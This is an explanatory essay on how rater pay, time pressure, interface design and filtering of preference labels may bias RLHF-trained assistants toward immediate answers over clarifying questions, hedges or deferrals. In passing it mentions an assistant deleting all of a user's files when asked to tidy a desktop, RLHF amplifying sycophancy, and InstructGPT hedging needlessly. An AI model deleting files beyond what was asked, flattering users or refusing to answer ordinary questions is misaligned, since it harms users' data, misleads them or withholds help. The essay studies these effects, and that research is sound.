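# How rater pay and task design may tilt preference data toward immediate answers

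## How do human comparisons train an assistant, and where could a tilt enter?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker), usually paid, reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. The developer collects tens of thousands of these judgements and adjusts the assistant to produce the kind of replies raters preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters may earn a fixed sum for each comparison, may work against a clock, and usually see only the next reply, not how the user would have responded to it. These conditions may lead raters to mark down replies that ask a question, hedge or decline to settle the matter, which would teach assistants to answer at once when they should not.

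OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. An assistant could respond to that request in at least four ways. In an immediate answer, it tries to complete the request at once and assumes whatever the user left unsaid, so it sorts the files into folders and bins whatever looks old. With a clarifying question, it checks what the user meant before answering, for example by asking, "Should I only file things away, or may I delete some of them?" In a hedge, it uses wording that marks uncertainty, such as "These twelve look like duplicates, but I'm not sure, so check before you empty the bin." In a deferral, it declines to settle the matter and either admits ignorance or sends the user to a better source, as in "Some of these belong to a shared project,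 and your colleague would know which are still in use."

An immediate answer is best when nearly everyone who makes the request means the same thing, or when a wrong guess is easy to undo. A clarifying question is better when the likely readings call for different actions and the wrong one would do lasting damage. A hedged answer works when it is probably right and easy to check, and deferring works when someone else has the missing fact. Under OpenAI's similar guidance, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and express uncertainty to limit the harm of mistakes. Training must then settle most of what counts as appropriate.

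Raters are right to prefer an immediate answer when the alternative is a pointless question. Here, a tilt means that labels systematically favour immediate answers more often than fully informed users would once the exchange is over.

### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a training method that much later work adopted. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team converted each ranking into preference pairs. A preference pair is two replies to the same prompt, with a label marking the one the rater preferred as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of four replies yields six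 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, higher for replies that raters would prefer. Finally, the assistant wrote replies to prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the assistant toward high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

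A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects the labels to the scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets it out in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for reply A. Suppose the immediate answer scores 1.2 and the clarifying question 0.8. The difference is 0.4, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses the immediate answer is sigmoid(0.4), or about 0.60. Scores of 11.2 and 10.8 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

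Training runs this calculation backwards, adjusting the scores to minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. This brings the predicted shares as close as possible to the shares in the labels. If 60% of labels favour the immediate answer, the gap in scores settles near ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula doesn't account for why raters chose as they did, so a label from someone who weighed both replies for five minutes counts as much as one from someone who skimmed them for twenty seconds.

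Regardless of pay, the 2022 set-up was already poorly suited to clarifying questions. The contractors had to infer what the user meant, and their instructions told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, even though a question would often be the best reply to those prompts. The reinforcement learning stage then ended each episode after one reply and one score, so it never included the next turn, where a clarifying question becomes useful.

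### How much human comparison data remains in use

Since then developers have also trained models on preference labels written by other AI models and on rewards based on results a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of his book, says the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, though he reports that frontier labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent.

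AI labels are attractive because they are much cheaper than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on human data with models trained on synthetic data at equal cost, estimating $1.30 for a human preference pair and one to two cents for a synthetic one. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. On helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. An AI judge chose the winning replies, so the results may somewhat favour AI-labelled data.

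Published training recipes vary a good deal in where their rewards come from. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 50,000 of them from two human-annotated collections. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large training stage with automatically checked rewards for coding, maths, search and chat. The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026) bought no new human labels and took their scores from an existing open reward model.

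Human comparisons are still used because a program cannot easily check qualities such as whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Whether an assistant should have asked before acting looks similarly hard for a program to judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* supplied 40,000 of the Nemotron-Cascade pairs, and the AI judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) was trained using the HelpSteer3 framework, so a tilt in the human labels could also affect replies that no human rated.

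### Pay, time and the one visible reply

Per-item pay, or piece rate, is a fixed sum for each finished task, so a rater who takes more time to be careful earns less per hour. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who takes two minutes on each earns $15 an hour, and one who takes four earns $7.50. Hourly pay doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so the employer bears the cost of the extra time, although an employer who sets quotas can still pressure raters to work quickly. A time limit constrains even raters who would accept lower pay to do the task properly. Per-item pay and time limits both give raters a reason to satisfice, which means to save effort by giving the first acceptable response instead of the best-considered one.

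In single-turn judging, the usual arrangement, the rater judges a reply from the conversation so far, without seeing what would follow it. Lambert notes that developers normally collect preferences only on the final prompt of a conversation, and Wang and colleagues asked for judgements on the last assistant turn. To value a clarifying question correctly, the rater has to imagine the user's answer and the better reply it makes possible, while the immediate answer is already complete. In double-turn judging, the rater chooses only after the user has responded and the model has replied again, so the rater doesn't have to imagine either step. Researchers have tried this on ambiguous questions.

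These conditions may well compound one another. Imagining the rest of a conversation takes time, and raters paid a piece rate earn less per hour when they spend longer on each comparison. This is an inference from the incentives, though, and a skilled rater may need only a few seconds.

### What would have to be true

Pay and task design can make assistants answer too readily only if three claims hold: working conditions change raters' judgements, the changed judgements lean toward immediate answers, and training passes that lean on to the assistant. No published experiment appears to vary pay or time limits and then count how often raters reject clarifying questions in favour of immediate answers, so the case has to combine separate findings.

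Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, come closest to describing every step from rater conditions to model behaviour. They propose that sustained strain changes what raters reward, that a reward model can learn this change, and that optimisation can then amplify it. They focus on distress rather than haste, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements.

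Conditions plausibly change raters' judgements, but work on RLHF tends to assume this rather than test it. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that time pressure encourages "snap judgments", but they do not test the claim. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' preferences reflected the instructions and the fact that this was "a paid job", and call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels. Lambert still describes the effect of small interface changes as not well studied.

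Haste could tilt preference data either toward or away from immediate answers. A hurried rater might favour the reply that seems finished, which would count against a clarifying question. But the rater might equally favour the reply that is quicker to read, and a question is usually shorter than an answer. Counting how often raters chose questions and hedges in existing labels can show a tilt, but not what caused it.

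Some evidence suggests that unstable judgement can lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is a correlation between raters, and rating harm is a different kind of judgement from comparing answers. The scale may also explain part of the gap, because raters can only err downward on a prompt that deserves 100.

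The claim about training has the strongest support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how a bias toward agreeing with the user grows during optimisation. In the idealised case, the trained assistant gives each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Any behaviour that tends to occur with higher values of that multiplier becomes more common. Their theorem applies beyond sycophancy to any bounded property of a reply, including whether it asks a clarifying question. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. The size of the shift also depends on the starting point, because if a model almost never asks questions, the rate can't drop much further.

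InstructGPT, the assistant that Ouyang and colleagues trained, is a probable case of a tilt in human comparisons reaching the finished assistant, though the tilt was toward caution rather than immediate answers. The team had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the finished assistant hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The team suspects that the contractors rewarded hedging and that the reward model picked this up. If so, instructions can move an assistant toward caution as well as away from it, and any effect of pay and time on the labels is added to the effect of the instructions.

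### Random error and a shared lean

Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller. Over tens of thousands of labels, hasty raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that favour the same kind of answer do not.

If informed users would prefer the clarifying question on 60% of requests, careful raters would choose it in 600 of 1,000 labels. If 120 of those 1,000 labels are wrong at random, about 72 switch from the question to the immediate answer and 48 switch the other way, so the question still wins with 576. If all 120 errors switch from the question to the immediate answer, the question gets 480 labels and loses. The last column of the table applies the formula from Shapira and colleagues, with β set to 5, to an assistant that starts out asking half the time. The figures are illustrative,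 not measured.

| Labels | Share for the question | Score gap (question minus answer) | How often the trained assistant asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | +0.41 | 88% |
| 12% wrong, at random | 57.6% | +0.31 | 82% |
| 12% wrong, all one way | 48% | −0.08 | 40% |

The last two rows have the same number of bad labels. Buying more labels reduces only random sampling error. The measured share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels and about 0.16 with 100,000. As the developer buys more labels, the measurement approaches 57.6% in one case and 48% in the other, and in the second case the extra labels only make a wrong answer more precise.

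Reward models stay fairly accurate despite a good deal of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting a quarter of the labels at random lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, only from 0.843 to 0.804. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain why a bias that raters share is different. Independent effects centred on a stable preference fade as the dataset grows, but a persistent push in one direction remains, even when every rater works alone. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", and AI-written data the reverse. A tilt produced by shared working conditions would be an exception to that rule.

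Quality control based on agreement does not catch this either. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart. This reasonably guards against the occasional careless rater. But suppose four of five raters, all paid at the same rate and looking at the same screen, pass over a good clarifying question. Their labels agree, so the filter drops the label from the fifth rater, who took the time to imagine what the user would say next.

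## What do the public datasets record about pay, time and instructions?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid raters in two ways when collecting its public preference data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 30 "select" workers regularly received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs, and earned a set amount per task. The others came from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and earned an hourly wage.

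In a given week, MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons. The group had similar numbers of MTurk and Upwork workers, so the average MTurk worker produced roughly four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attribute this to MTurk workers opting in to more work and to a pay structure that "incentivized quicker conversations". They don't separate the two effects, so the gap in output doesn't show how much faster anyone worked. Working faster also doesn't necessarily change a worker's judgements. But most of the labels came from people who earned more per hour by finishing sooner.

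### What one task was, and what an extra turn cost

Anthropic's data has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part, and the pay terms are clearer for harmlessness. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had workers try to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour (red-teaming). Each task consisted of five conversations and paid MTurk workers between $7.50 and $9.50. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, which comes to $15–19. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The team asked for four turns per conversation but set no strict limit, and most conversations ended within one to four.

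The project's reported spending is consistent with this pay rate. At $7.50 for every five attempts, the dataset's 38,961 attempts would cost about $58,000, and Ganguli and colleagues report that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000.

Under these terms, workers earned nothing for an extra turn. A worker who completes two tasks an hour, with four turns per conversation, completes 20 turns in 30 minutes. That leaves 90 seconds per turn to write a message, wait for two replies, read both and choose. If each conversation runs one turn longer at the same pace, the task takes 37.5 minutes, and a $7.50 task pays $12 an hour instead of $15.

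Bai and colleagues don't give a price or a number of conversations per task for the helpfulness data. They say that a conversation typically contained about four comparisons, and that the company raised the rate when a slower model made tasks take longer. Their remark about quicker conversations suggests a fixed price per conversation or per batch. A worker paid per turn would have had a reason to hurry, but no reason to keep conversations short. So a longer helpfulness conversation probably cost an MTurk worker money, although the paper doesn't establish this.

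It is harder to say whether this made clarifying questions less attractive. In Anthropic's set-up, the rater is also the user. The rater types a request and picks one of two replies, and the conversation continues from there. A rater who picks a clarifying question has to answer it to make progress, while one who picks an immediate answer can finish. Of the arrangements developers have documented, this one lets pay influence the label most directly.

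The same terms could also favour questions. A worker trying to fill four turns may welcome a question, because replying "the blue one" takes less typing than writing a new request. A rater who made up the problem doesn't need the answer, so they can pick the response that asks a question and then leave. The effect of the terms depends largely on whether workers aimed to complete four turns or to stop as soon as they acceptably could.

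Raters who write their own requests also know what they meant, so they can see at once whether an immediate answer fits. If it does, the clarifying question in the competing response was unnecessary, at least for that rater.

In Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), MTurk workers compared models of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily up to the model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but workers chose the 52-billion-parameter model over that one only about 55% of the time. The researchers did not believe the two were equally capable. They blamed the raters' training and incentives, since workers had received only simple instructions and had "an implicit incentive to finish tasks quickly". They did not test this explanation, for example by slowing workers down. If they were right, haste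 made it harder for raters to tell good replies from slightly better ones, but that would not show whether it favoured immediate answers.

Several features of the 2022 project worked against rushing. Anthropic picked its select MTurk workers by spot-checking how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and it banned a few who produced very poor data. It kept in touch with the select group every day and often paid MTurk workers bonuses when technical problems held them up. The company aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, so someone who rushed through dull conversations risked losing steady work at a decent rate.

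Those terms are unusually good for MTurk. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that the platform's only pay rule is a minimum of one cent per task, however long the task takes, and cites mean earnings of $3.13 an hour and median earnings of $1.77. If per-task pay distorts judgement, the effect is probably mild in Anthropic's data.

### Why the released files cannot settle it

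In the dataset's documentation, Anthropic describes each line of its released preference files as a pair of texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The files have no field for the worker, the platform or the time taken, so outsiders can't use them to compare labels from task-paid and hourly workers directly.

The red-team transcripts include more detail. Each has an anonymous worker number and a marker showing whether the worker came from Upwork or MTurk, so someone could check whether hourly workers held longer conversations. But only 17 of the 324 red-team workers came from Upwork, and about 50 workers made some 80% of the attempts, so a difference between platforms could easily reflect the habits of a few people. The transcripts also leave out the replies workers rejected, so they can't be used to compare chosen and rejected replies.

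Even with complete records, the comparison would be rough. Workers chose their platform, and with it their form of pay. During the last phase of collection, Anthropic also let Upwork workers, but not MTurk workers, rewrite one of the replies. It recorded the rewritten reply as better than the original, in place of the usual comparison between two model replies. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

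### How Anthropic told raters to treat questions and doubt

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic define a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently, and asks relevant follow-up questions when it needs more information. Their definition of honesty includes expressing an appropriate level of uncertainty.

The short rater instructions in *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST*, which jareddk posted on GitHub, include little of this. They told raters to choose the more helpful and honest reply, warned them that the AI may fabricate information, and asked them to check facts if they could. They don't mention clarifying questions, pay or time. Anthropic kept the guidance loose on purpose in the 2022 project too, where Bai and colleagues largely let workers rely on their own intuitions about what "helpful" means.

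The 2022 project added a longer page of guidance for the helpfulness task, which explicitly credits clarifying questions. Raters are told to ask themselves whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to help directly or "to converse with me to elicit information" that would make it easier to help later. Raters are thus meant to consider what a question might lead to, which they would tend to miss if they judged only the next reply.

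The same page warns against needless questions. When a user asks for something practical, the assistant should realise that they want a concise response and avoid dragging out the exchange. In one worked example, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. A reply that calls the pets cute and asks for a description is friendly but indirect, since the assistant doesn't need the description to start helping. That seems right, but the published excerpts have no matching example where a good question is better than a premature answer. A rater who remembers examples better than principles could conclude that questions are mostly unnecessary.

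The instructions are more favourable to hedges and deferrals. In another example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic calls an invented price of $317 "a terrible response". A good response admits that the assistant can't search the internet and so can't help. Raters should prefer a reply that admits the same limit, recommends a search engine and gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars. On important or sensitive questions, the assistant should be humbler still and encourage the user to see an expert. If raters in this dataset favoured confident answers over honest doubt, they were going against their instructions.

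It's unclear how closely raters read this guidance. The basic instructions popped up when a worker first loaded the screen, but the longer page sat behind a link, and a worker paid by the task would have read it unpaid. However, when Anthropic first reviewed its workforce, about 20 MTurk workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and for someone who does hundreds of tasks, reading one page adds very little time per task.

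Raters probably saw some replies that asked a question or held off answering. The project's earliest model, which produced the replies for 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, had learned to imitate the effect of a long prompt made up of 14 invented conversations. The same GitHub post includes that prompt. In the first conversation, a user asks whether adding salt matters when making spaghetti, and the assistant checks whether they mean salt in the boiling water. In another, the assistant asks whether "dictionaries" refers to the programming language Python. When a user asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant suggests Google or Wikipedia, and it offers a hedged recollection only after the user explains that they have no internet access.

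For the harmlessness data, red-team workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and training treated the other as preferred. A refusal, or a question about why the user wants to know, will usually do less harm than going along with a dangerous request, so it should usually be the preferred reply. Bai and colleagues report about 44,000 red-team comparisons and 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, and they warn that too much focus on avoiding harm can produce replies that fail to meet the user's needs. Any search for a tilt toward immediate answers should analyse the two parts separately, because a tilt toward caution in one could hide it in the other.

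### InstructGPT's clock, workload and guidelines

OpenAI has not released the comparisons behind InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues published much of the labelling procedure. They hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, but do not say whether the contractors were paid by the hour or by the item. Of the 19 who answered a satisfaction survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral, though someone can be happy with their pay and still have a reason to rush.

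The published screenshot of the labelling screen shows a running clock marked "Total time", at 5 minutes 39 seconds, and buttons to submit or skip. The paper doesn't explain the clock, which may have been for hourly billing, for managers to monitor the pace, or for the contractors' own information. The paper doesn't mention a time limit, but a visible clock might hurry some people anyway, depending on what they think it is for.

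The work also involved more than choosing between two replies. In the interface shown in the paper, a contractor scores each reply from 1 to 7 and answers eight yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contains violent content. The contractor then ranks all the replies. Four replies require 36 entries before the ranking, and nine require 81. None of the yes-or-no questions is about whether the assistant should have asked a clarifying question before answering. One is whether the reply "fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and a contractor could plausibly tick "yes" for a clarifying question, since it hasn't done the task yet.

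These contractors judged requests that other people had written, so unlike Anthropic's raters, they didn't know firsthand what the requests were meant to achieve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what a user intended. When that happens, an immediate answer that fits the contractor's reading looks correct, even if it would have disappointed the user, and a clarifying question looks unnecessary.

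OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness while contractors labelled the training data, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The guidelines in the paper come from the final evaluation, and the team revised its instructions during the project, so the published version is an imperfect record of the instructions contractors had when labelling the training data. The training version may well have been less favourable to hedges and deferrals, which tend to trade some usefulness for accuracy.

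In the published version of the guidelines, asking for clarification counts as helpful if an instruction is "too confusing", provided the reply explains what is confusing. Contractors are also told to reward a reply that answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. Both rules are sensible, but they leave out an important kind of request, such as "Clean up my desktop", that isn't confusing but has more than one reasonable meaning. A contractor who applied the guidelines literally would have some reason to reward a confident guess at what the user meant, but no particular reason to reward a clarifying question.

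Under another rule, replies should not assume context that the user didn't give. If the user asks for a polite response to an email, for instance, the assistant shouldn't invent a scheduling conflict. This gives contractors some grounds to mark down an immediate answer that fills in missing facts. In borderline cases, contractors should choose the reply they would rather get from a customer assistant, and good customer assistants ask plenty of questions.

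OpenAI's guidelines also give "It's not totally clear" as an example of a bad reply to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never went to jail, so the assistant should correct the premise. OpenAI was right to reject this hedge, because it presents a settled matter as an open one. The example doesn't justify marking down honest uncertainty, but a contractor in a hurry might mark that down too.

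When truthfulness and helpfulness conflict, the more truthful reply should usually rank higher in the final evaluation. The exception is a reply that is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. A careful deferral should therefore rank above a fluent but unreliable answer to a medical question, though it could rank lower on an everyday question, perhaps rightly.

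### What other projects disclose about pay

Developers often report pay as an hourly figure, which can conceal whether raters were paid by the hour or by the task. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), which released data for training separate models of helpfulness and harm, a contract with an outside company estimated average wages at $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about 2 to 2.6 times the local average. The workers had eight-hour weekdays and free weekends, which sounds more like regular employment than piecework. But an employer can also calculate an average hourly wage for pieceworkers, as Anthropic did when it checked its red-team rates against the minimum wage. An hourly average helps a reader judge whether the pay was fair, but not whether a rater lost money by spending an extra minute on a difficult comparison.

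Volunteers rated the replies in OpenAssistant, another public dataset, so per-item pay could not have hurried them. That makes it a useful comparison, although volunteers probably differ from paid workers in other ways too.

Some projects outside preference data have published more exact terms. *DoQA* (2020), a collection of question-and-answer dialogues, paid MTurk workers 33 cents for each question or answer they wrote, but only 5 cents for "I don't know". The paper explains that saying "I don't know" takes less effort than searching a passage for the answer, so equal pay would have encouraged workers to give up early. But a worker who had searched properly and was still unsure also lost 28 cents by saying so. Preference raters judge replies instead of writing them, so these terms do not carry over directly, but they show how a sensible precaution against laziness can also penalise honest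 doubt.

Pay can also rise with the length of a conversation. *CRWIZ* (2020), in which participants dealt with a simulated emergency through dialogue, first paid a flat $1.40 per dialogue. After pilot runs, it switched to 15 cents a minute, up to 90 cents for six minutes, with a bonus for completing the task, and found this the most successful and cost-effective way to keep people talking. Under these terms, participants would have been paid for the time they spent answering a clarifying question, up to the six-minute limit. Anthropic's red-team workers on MTurk had no such compensation.

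The table sets out the four best-documented cases. The 2021 project is a forerunner of Anthropic's public dataset.

| Project | Who rated | Pay | Time limit | What raters saw | Ties and skips | Questions, hedges and deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model comparisons, 2021, Askell and colleagues | US-based MTurk workers with a "master" qualification | Amount not stated; "implicit incentive to finish tasks quickly" | Not stated | Two replies at each turn of the rater's own conversation | Smaller buttons for close or uncertain choices; skips not stated | Not stated in the short instructions |
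| Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2022, Bai and colleagues | US-based MTurk workers and Upwork freelancers | MTurk by task, Upwork by the hour; amounts not stated | Not stated | Two replies at each turn; the chosen one continues the conversation | Weakest preferences dropped; skips not stated | Credit for questions that gather useful information, none for irrelevant ones; humility and referral to experts encouraged |
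| Anthropic's red-team data, 2022, Ganguli and colleagues | 307 MTurk workers and 17 Upwork freelancers, all in the US | MTurk $7.50–9.50 per five conversations; Upwork $20 an hour | Not stated; four turns requested | Two replies at each turn; the more harmful one continues the conversation | Weakest preferences dropped; skips not stated | "Harmful" left undefined; select workers could count confident errors as harmful |
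| InstructGPT, 2022, Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Basis not stated | Not stated; clock on screen | Four to nine replies to someone else's prompt | Ties encouraged, then dropped; skip button for very unclear tasks | Final evaluation: clarification helps if an instruction is "too confusing"; misleading hedges rejected |

### How skips, ties and agreement filters could remove the wrong cases

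Each of the 2022 projects left some comparisons out of the reward model's training data. This could tilt the data, depending on which comparisons the developers removed. The papers do not describe the removed comparisons in enough detail to check, so the effects below are inferences from the rules.

OpenAI's rule about skipping very unclear prompts probably covered many that were confusing enough for a clarifying question to earn credit under the evaluation guidelines. If contractors skipped them, the reward model's training data would have contained clarifying questions mainly on prompts that were clear enough to keep, where a question is more often a waste of time. The model could correctly learn to score questions low on those prompts, then wrongly do the same on unclear ones.

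There is a good reason to skip unclear prompts, though. A contractor who can't tell what the user wanted can't judge whether an answer is correct, and forcing a choice might only add random error. The rule also leaves in many somewhat ambiguous prompts. The contractors had to infer the user's intent on those as best they could, which may make them more sympathetic to a reply that also infers it.

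Anthropic and OpenAI also left out close calls. Anthropic let raters express a strong or weak preference and told them to use the smaller buttons if two replies seemed about equal or they weren't sure. It then kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest option, and weighted them equally. OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark ties between replies of similar quality, then excluded those ties from the reward model's training.

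Suppose 100 raters compare a clarifying question with an immediate answer. Thirty clearly prefer the answer and 20 clearly prefer the question. The other 50 choose the weakest preference rating, 35 of them for the question and 15 for the answer. Overall, 55% of raters prefer the question. If the developer removes the weakest preferences, that share falls to 40%, or 20 of the remaining 50 raters.

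These numbers are invented, and the result depends on hesitant raters leaning differently from confident ones. If 20 of the 50 weak preferences had favoured the question and 30 the answer, the question's share would have been 40% both before and after the weak preferences were removed. Raters who favour the question may be reluctant to mark a strong preference because the question's benefit depends on a reply they haven't seen. But raters may also hesitate over an immediate answer because they can't verify it, in which case removing weak preferences would reduce support for the answer.

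Agreement filters have a more predictable effect. A developer might keep a comparison only if three independent raters all make the same choice. If each rater has a 40% chance of preferring the question, all three choose it 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and all three choose the answer 21.6% of the time (0.6³). The filter therefore keeps only 28% of comparisons, and the question is preferred in about 23% of those, down from 40%.

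In general, the rule turns odds of p to (1 − p) into odds of p³ to (1 − p)³. Because reward models learn the logarithm of the odds, this triples the gap in scores. In the example, the question's score goes from about 0.41 points below the answer's to about 1.22 below. The rule doesn't create a tilt, but it enlarges an existing one in either direction, so a 60% share for the question would become 77%.

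The same rule also changes the mix of requests. It keeps about 73% of easy comparisons, where 90% of raters agree, compared with 28% of contested ones. If deciding whether to ask is often a matter of judgement, the filtered data will contain fewer of the cases from which an assistant could learn when to ask. The HelpSteer3-Preference filter tolerated small differences, so its effect should be in the same direction but weaker.

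OpenAI applied a related filter to people, choosing contractors partly by how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. This would favor contractors who shared the researchers' attitude to questions and hedges, whether the researchers valued a well-judged question or found questions tiresome.

Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the worry about contested cases. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's conversations, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, the better reply became harder to pick. Filtering by agreement would have counted against the workers who brought the hardest requests, so Anthropic judged workers by the quality of their conversations instead. The labels were noisy as a result, and Anthropic's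 own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

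## Does pay per item change how people judge?

A rater paid 50 cents per comparison earns $15.00 an hour by spending two minutes on each, but only $8.57 by spending three and a half. Hourly pay avoids this loss unless the employer sets a quota. If the quota is 25 comparisons an hour, a rater has 2.4 minutes for each, and one who takes three and a half will finish only 17 and may lose the work.

A higher fee may make the slower pace affordable, but it doesn't remove the incentive to speed up. At $1.00 a comparison, the same two raters make $30.00 and $17.14, so the slower one still earns 57% of what the faster one does.

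Crowdworkers also spend unpaid time on activities such as searching for tasks. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that puts this at 18 minutes for every paid hour. Counting that time, the $15.00 wage falls to $11.54 and the $8.57 wage to $6.59, below the US federal minimum of $7.25. Raters with a steady supply of comparisons probably lose less time.

Employers usually set a flat fee by estimating how long the task will take, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Lim and Huang (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, cite one case in which workers received 168% more than intended and another in which they received 16% less. For a target of $15 an hour, that would mean $40.20 and $12.60. A single fee also treats all items alike, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation practice, calls problematic when some are more complex than others.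 At 50 cents per item, for example, a rater earns the same for comparing two pancake recipes as for comparing two answers about drug interactions. Requests that might deserve a clarifying question probably take more work to judge than most, since the rater has to think through more than one interpretation.

### Why haste alone does not favour answers

The fee is the same whichever reply the rater picks. Per-item pay therefore rewards finishing, and it doesn't by itself reward choosing immediate answers.

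Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who judges some comparisons properly and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters prefer a clarifying question over an immediate answer, random errors like these shrink the question's lead but can't reduce its share of the labels to less than half.

On a clear request, where careful raters choose the immediate answer 90% of the time, choosing at random on 30% of comparisons lowers that share to 78%. If most requests are clear, which seems likely, random choices would make raters pick clarifying questions too often overall. Haste can therefore tilt the data toward immediate answers only if hurried raters take a shortcut that favours those answers.

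Raters might take a shortcut by avoiding extra conversation. Anthropic's raters, for example, could pass over responses that ask questions, because if they chose one they would have to answer it. This can't affect raters who judge other people's prompts and never continue the conversation.

Skipping the fact-check could have a wider effect. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. One reply gives a confident answer, and the other expresses uncertainty and recommends asking a pharmacist. If the confident answer is wrong one time in five, a rater who looks it up will choose the deferral in those cases. A rater who doesn't look it up sees a useful reply next to an unhelpful one every time. The resulting errors all favour the immediate answer, because a deferral makes few claims that could be false. This seems the most plausible way for per-item pay to make raters choose hedges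 and deferrals less often, though it applies less to clarifying questions.

There is some evidence that looking things up improves preference labels. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons, which the developers then used to improve a reward model. The model's average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes about each task, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other AI models. Raters who only read the two replies evidently miss a lot. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because the annotators with tools had more information as well as more to do, and it didn't count how often annotators preferred hedged replies.

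A hurried rater might also judge a reply by how complete it looks. An answer with five numbered steps looks more complete than a question such as "Which version are you using?", even when the question is the right response.

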